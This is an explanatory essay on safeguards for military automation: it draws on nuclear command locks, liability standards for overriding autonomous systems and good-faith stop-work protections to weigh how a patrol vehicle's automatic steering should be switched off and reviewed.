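Nuclear forces use some of the strictest safeguards because a single unauthorised launch could kill millions. When a crew of two at a US Minuteman missile base receives a launch order, both must agree that it is genuine. They compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks. Each crew member can open only one lock. They must then turn two launch keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another launch centre must also check the order and turn its keys.

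Many American nuclear weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links. The weapon won't arm without the right code, so a soldier or thief who has only the weapon can't use it. US missile submarines protect some of their launch keys in a similar way. The keys are in safes on board, but nobody on board has the combination until it arrives with the launch order.

Such locks can also block a legitimate order. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists "assured" and "timely" beside "secure" among the official requirements for US nuclear command, and notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force kept an unlocking code for the missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 because commanders feared that a real code would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied ever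 using that code, but if Blair was right, the people in charge of the missiles routinely bypassed the lock.

The nuclear rules make it hard to launch and easy not to. That approach can't simply carry over to the patrol vehicle, where switching off the steering may be dangerous or may save the crew. Requiring two keys makes more sense for commands that are dangerous and rarely urgent, such as disabling hazard detection across the fleet.

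### Three types of safeguard, and the one commanders resist

Torges, who warned that automation could leave a military with a single point of failure, sorts the nuclear safeguards into three types and proposes using them for military AI. Integrity of command uses authentication and well-protected communications to ensure that the force obeys only genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoids weaknesses shared by every unit. Soundness of command checks whether an order is acceptable, either by requiring more than one party to agree before the force is committed or by letting those lower in the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as legality.

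For the patrol vehicles, integrity means that a stranger can't send the stop command. Containment means that one stolen password can't disable all 300 vehicles. The army could also buy the backup controllers from two suppliers, so that one software fault wouldn't affect them all, though it would have to test and maintain both designs. Soundness means that a vehicle can refuse even a genuine order from the top of the chain of command. It might, for example, reject an order to drive into a minefield on its map. A machine can check that rule if the map is right, but building one that reliably recognises an unlawful order would be much harder.

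Torges expects militaries to adopt integrity and containment willingly because both protect the commander's control. Soundness, however, limits the commander, who usually has to agree to it first. The nuclear launch procedure has the same gap, since two officers in a missile silo check that an order is authentic but nobody has to check the president's judgement. Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him.

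Officers have sometimes also resisted locks that protect their superiors' control. According to British documents that the BBC reported in 2007, the Royal Navy argued against coded locks on its nuclear weapons because it would be insulting to suggest that senior officers might disobey orders. People at every level may therefore object to a safeguard that restricts them, even if they want one for the level below. A parliament or defence ministry could make the safeguard a condition of funding, so that the commander it restricts would not decide whether to adopt it.

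### Who answers for a mistaken override

Logs and reviews help only if people know how reviewers will judge their decisions to override. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp propose a standard for autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*. Under this standard, a person who overrides the weapon would bear no responsibility for the result if the decision was justifiable in the circumstances. The person would be responsible if the decision was unjustifiable and led to an unlawful or more harmful outcome.

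Suppose the driver blocks a swerve and the vehicle hits a mine that the component had correctly detected. If the component had swerved at nothing twenty times that morning, blocking the next swerve may have been reasonable. It would be harder to justify if the commander had just warned of mines and told the driver to trust the detector. The reviewers have to judge the driver by the information the driver had at the time, not by the outcome.

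The Lieber Institute article assumes that the state has already confirmed that the weapon can comply with the law of armed conflict. The machine's decision therefore becomes the default, and a person who overrides it has to justify doing so. This assumption would be unfair to a driver whose component had never been tested in dust. In that case, the army should have to show why it expected the driver to rely on the component.

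A person can also be at fault for leaving a faulty component on. Devitt (2022), writing about AI that helps choose military targets, sets out when a person deserves moral blame. Their action must have been faulty and a significant cause of the harm. It is reckless if they foresaw harm and did nothing to prevent it, and negligent if they never considered that harm was probable. They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. Someone who was coerced isn't blameworthy. Nor is someone who had bad information, unless they kept themselves from getting better information.

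By this test, a driver who had one second to react doesn't deserve blame for a missed stop. A driver who had muted the warnings to listen to music might, because the driver caused that ignorance. If the commander had threatened to punish any stop, more of the blame would fall on the commander.

Devitt warns that society is likely to punish operators after an accident, while those who create, deploy and maintain the system face little accountability. The operator then becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its maker. Devitt calls such people "cooked apples" rather than bad apples, because they are decent people whose organisation has put them in an untenable position. She proposes interviewing operators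 about how responsible they feel for decisions and assessing the risk as employers assess other workplace hazards. An army could do this before an accident, while it can still move a switch or rewrite a rule.

Penalties also change when people use the switch. In the swerve example, blocking a correct swerve loses 10 and allowing a wrong one loses 20. If q is the chance that the swerve is wrong, the driver should block it when:

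20 × q > 10 × (1 − q)

This is true when q is above one third. If the driver also expects a punishment worth 30 for every wrongful stop, the right-hand side becomes 40 × (1 − q), and the driver blocks the swerve only when q is above two thirds. A driver who thinks the component is slightly more likely to be wrong than right would then let it steer. If the army instead punishes only missed stops, also by 30, the driver blocks every swerve with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. Punishing either kind of honest mistake therefore moves the driver away from the best decision for the team.

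Jensen and Sharp expect that, even without punishment, people will hesitate to override an accurate machine because it makes them doubt their own judgement. They want states to stress repeatedly that overriding is desirable when circumstances call for it.

### Protecting people who stop in good faith

In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen high above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift, and the company gave them written reprimands. The case reached the US Supreme Court, which in 1980 upheld a rule protecting employees who refuse dangerous work. The rule applies only if they reasonably believe, in good faith, that the work could kill or seriously injure them, and they have no reasonable alternative and too little time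 to get the danger removed through the normal channels.

The rule is narrower than the patrol vehicle's driver needs. It protects people who refuse to do a dangerous job themselves, but the driver may want to switch off a machine that endangers somebody else. It also doesn't cover soldiers. The offshore stop-work rule comes closer because it protects anyone who halts the work over an imminent danger. An army could write a similar promise into its standing orders, but drivers will judge it by how the army treats the first driver who stops a convoy when there was no danger.

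Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally won't impose a penalty, as long as the violation wasn't a crime and the pilot has a clean recent record. The patrol vehicle's drivers could get the same protection for knocking the switch by accident. They could then report the accident instead of saying that the component had "turned itself off", and the unit would learn that the switch is in the wrong place.

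Rules that protect people who override the AI in good faith can also protect a saboteur who claims to have done so. The log helps the unit distinguish between them. A driver who stops the component once near a minefield and describes what happened deserves the benefit of the doubt. If the same driver has stopped it near four minefields and the sensors were working each time, the unit has good reason to investigate. The unit can take a driver off driving duty during an inquiry without treating this as a punishment, provided the driver's pay and rank stay the same.

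### Locks before use or review afterwards

An army with a limited budget could focus mainly on strict locks that prevent misuse, or it could let those with the right to override use it freely and review their actions afterward.

| Misuse | Strict locks before use | Open access and strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Stop outsiders and some insiders | Identifies the culprit after the harm |
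| Private advantage | Stop it if a second person objects | Deters people who expect to keep their job |
| Coercion | Make it harder to force one person | Helps to clear the victim afterwards |
| Carelessness | Catch many slips | Shows which switches and screens cause slips |
| Routine bypassing | May encourage people to defeat the lock | Finds the habit and the reason for it |

Strict locks do the most harm when a stop is urgent. If a second person needs six seconds to confirm the driver's command, the vehicle, moving at 15 metres per second, travels another 90 metres before the component stops steering. The driver's stop then takes 112.5 metres instead of 22.5. If there is a washed-out culvert 60 metres ahead, the vehicle reaches it before the confirmation arrives.

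Suppose drivers across the fleet stop the component 10,000 times a year. Requiring a second person to confirm each stop would cause a six-second delay, which would lead to a crash in 200 cases, but it would also prevent ten acts of sabotage. With these invented numbers, confirmation is worthwhile only if an act of sabotage does more than 20 times as much harm as a crash. The army should therefore choose open access and review for the driver's switch.

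For the support centre's command to disable all 300 vehicles, however, two-person confirmation and authentication are worth the six-second delay. The centre already takes 20 seconds, and most of its good reasons for a fleet-wide stop build up over hours or days, so the extra time matters little. A single misuse could leave 300 crews without automatic steering, and a later review couldn't undo any resulting deaths.

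One switch can also combine the two approaches. The driver's stop could take effect at once, and the commander would then have a minute to confirm that the component should stay off. If the commander disagrees, the component comes back on once the driver is ready. This adds nothing to the 22.5 metres, and a second person can still notice if the driver has also switched off the mine detector.
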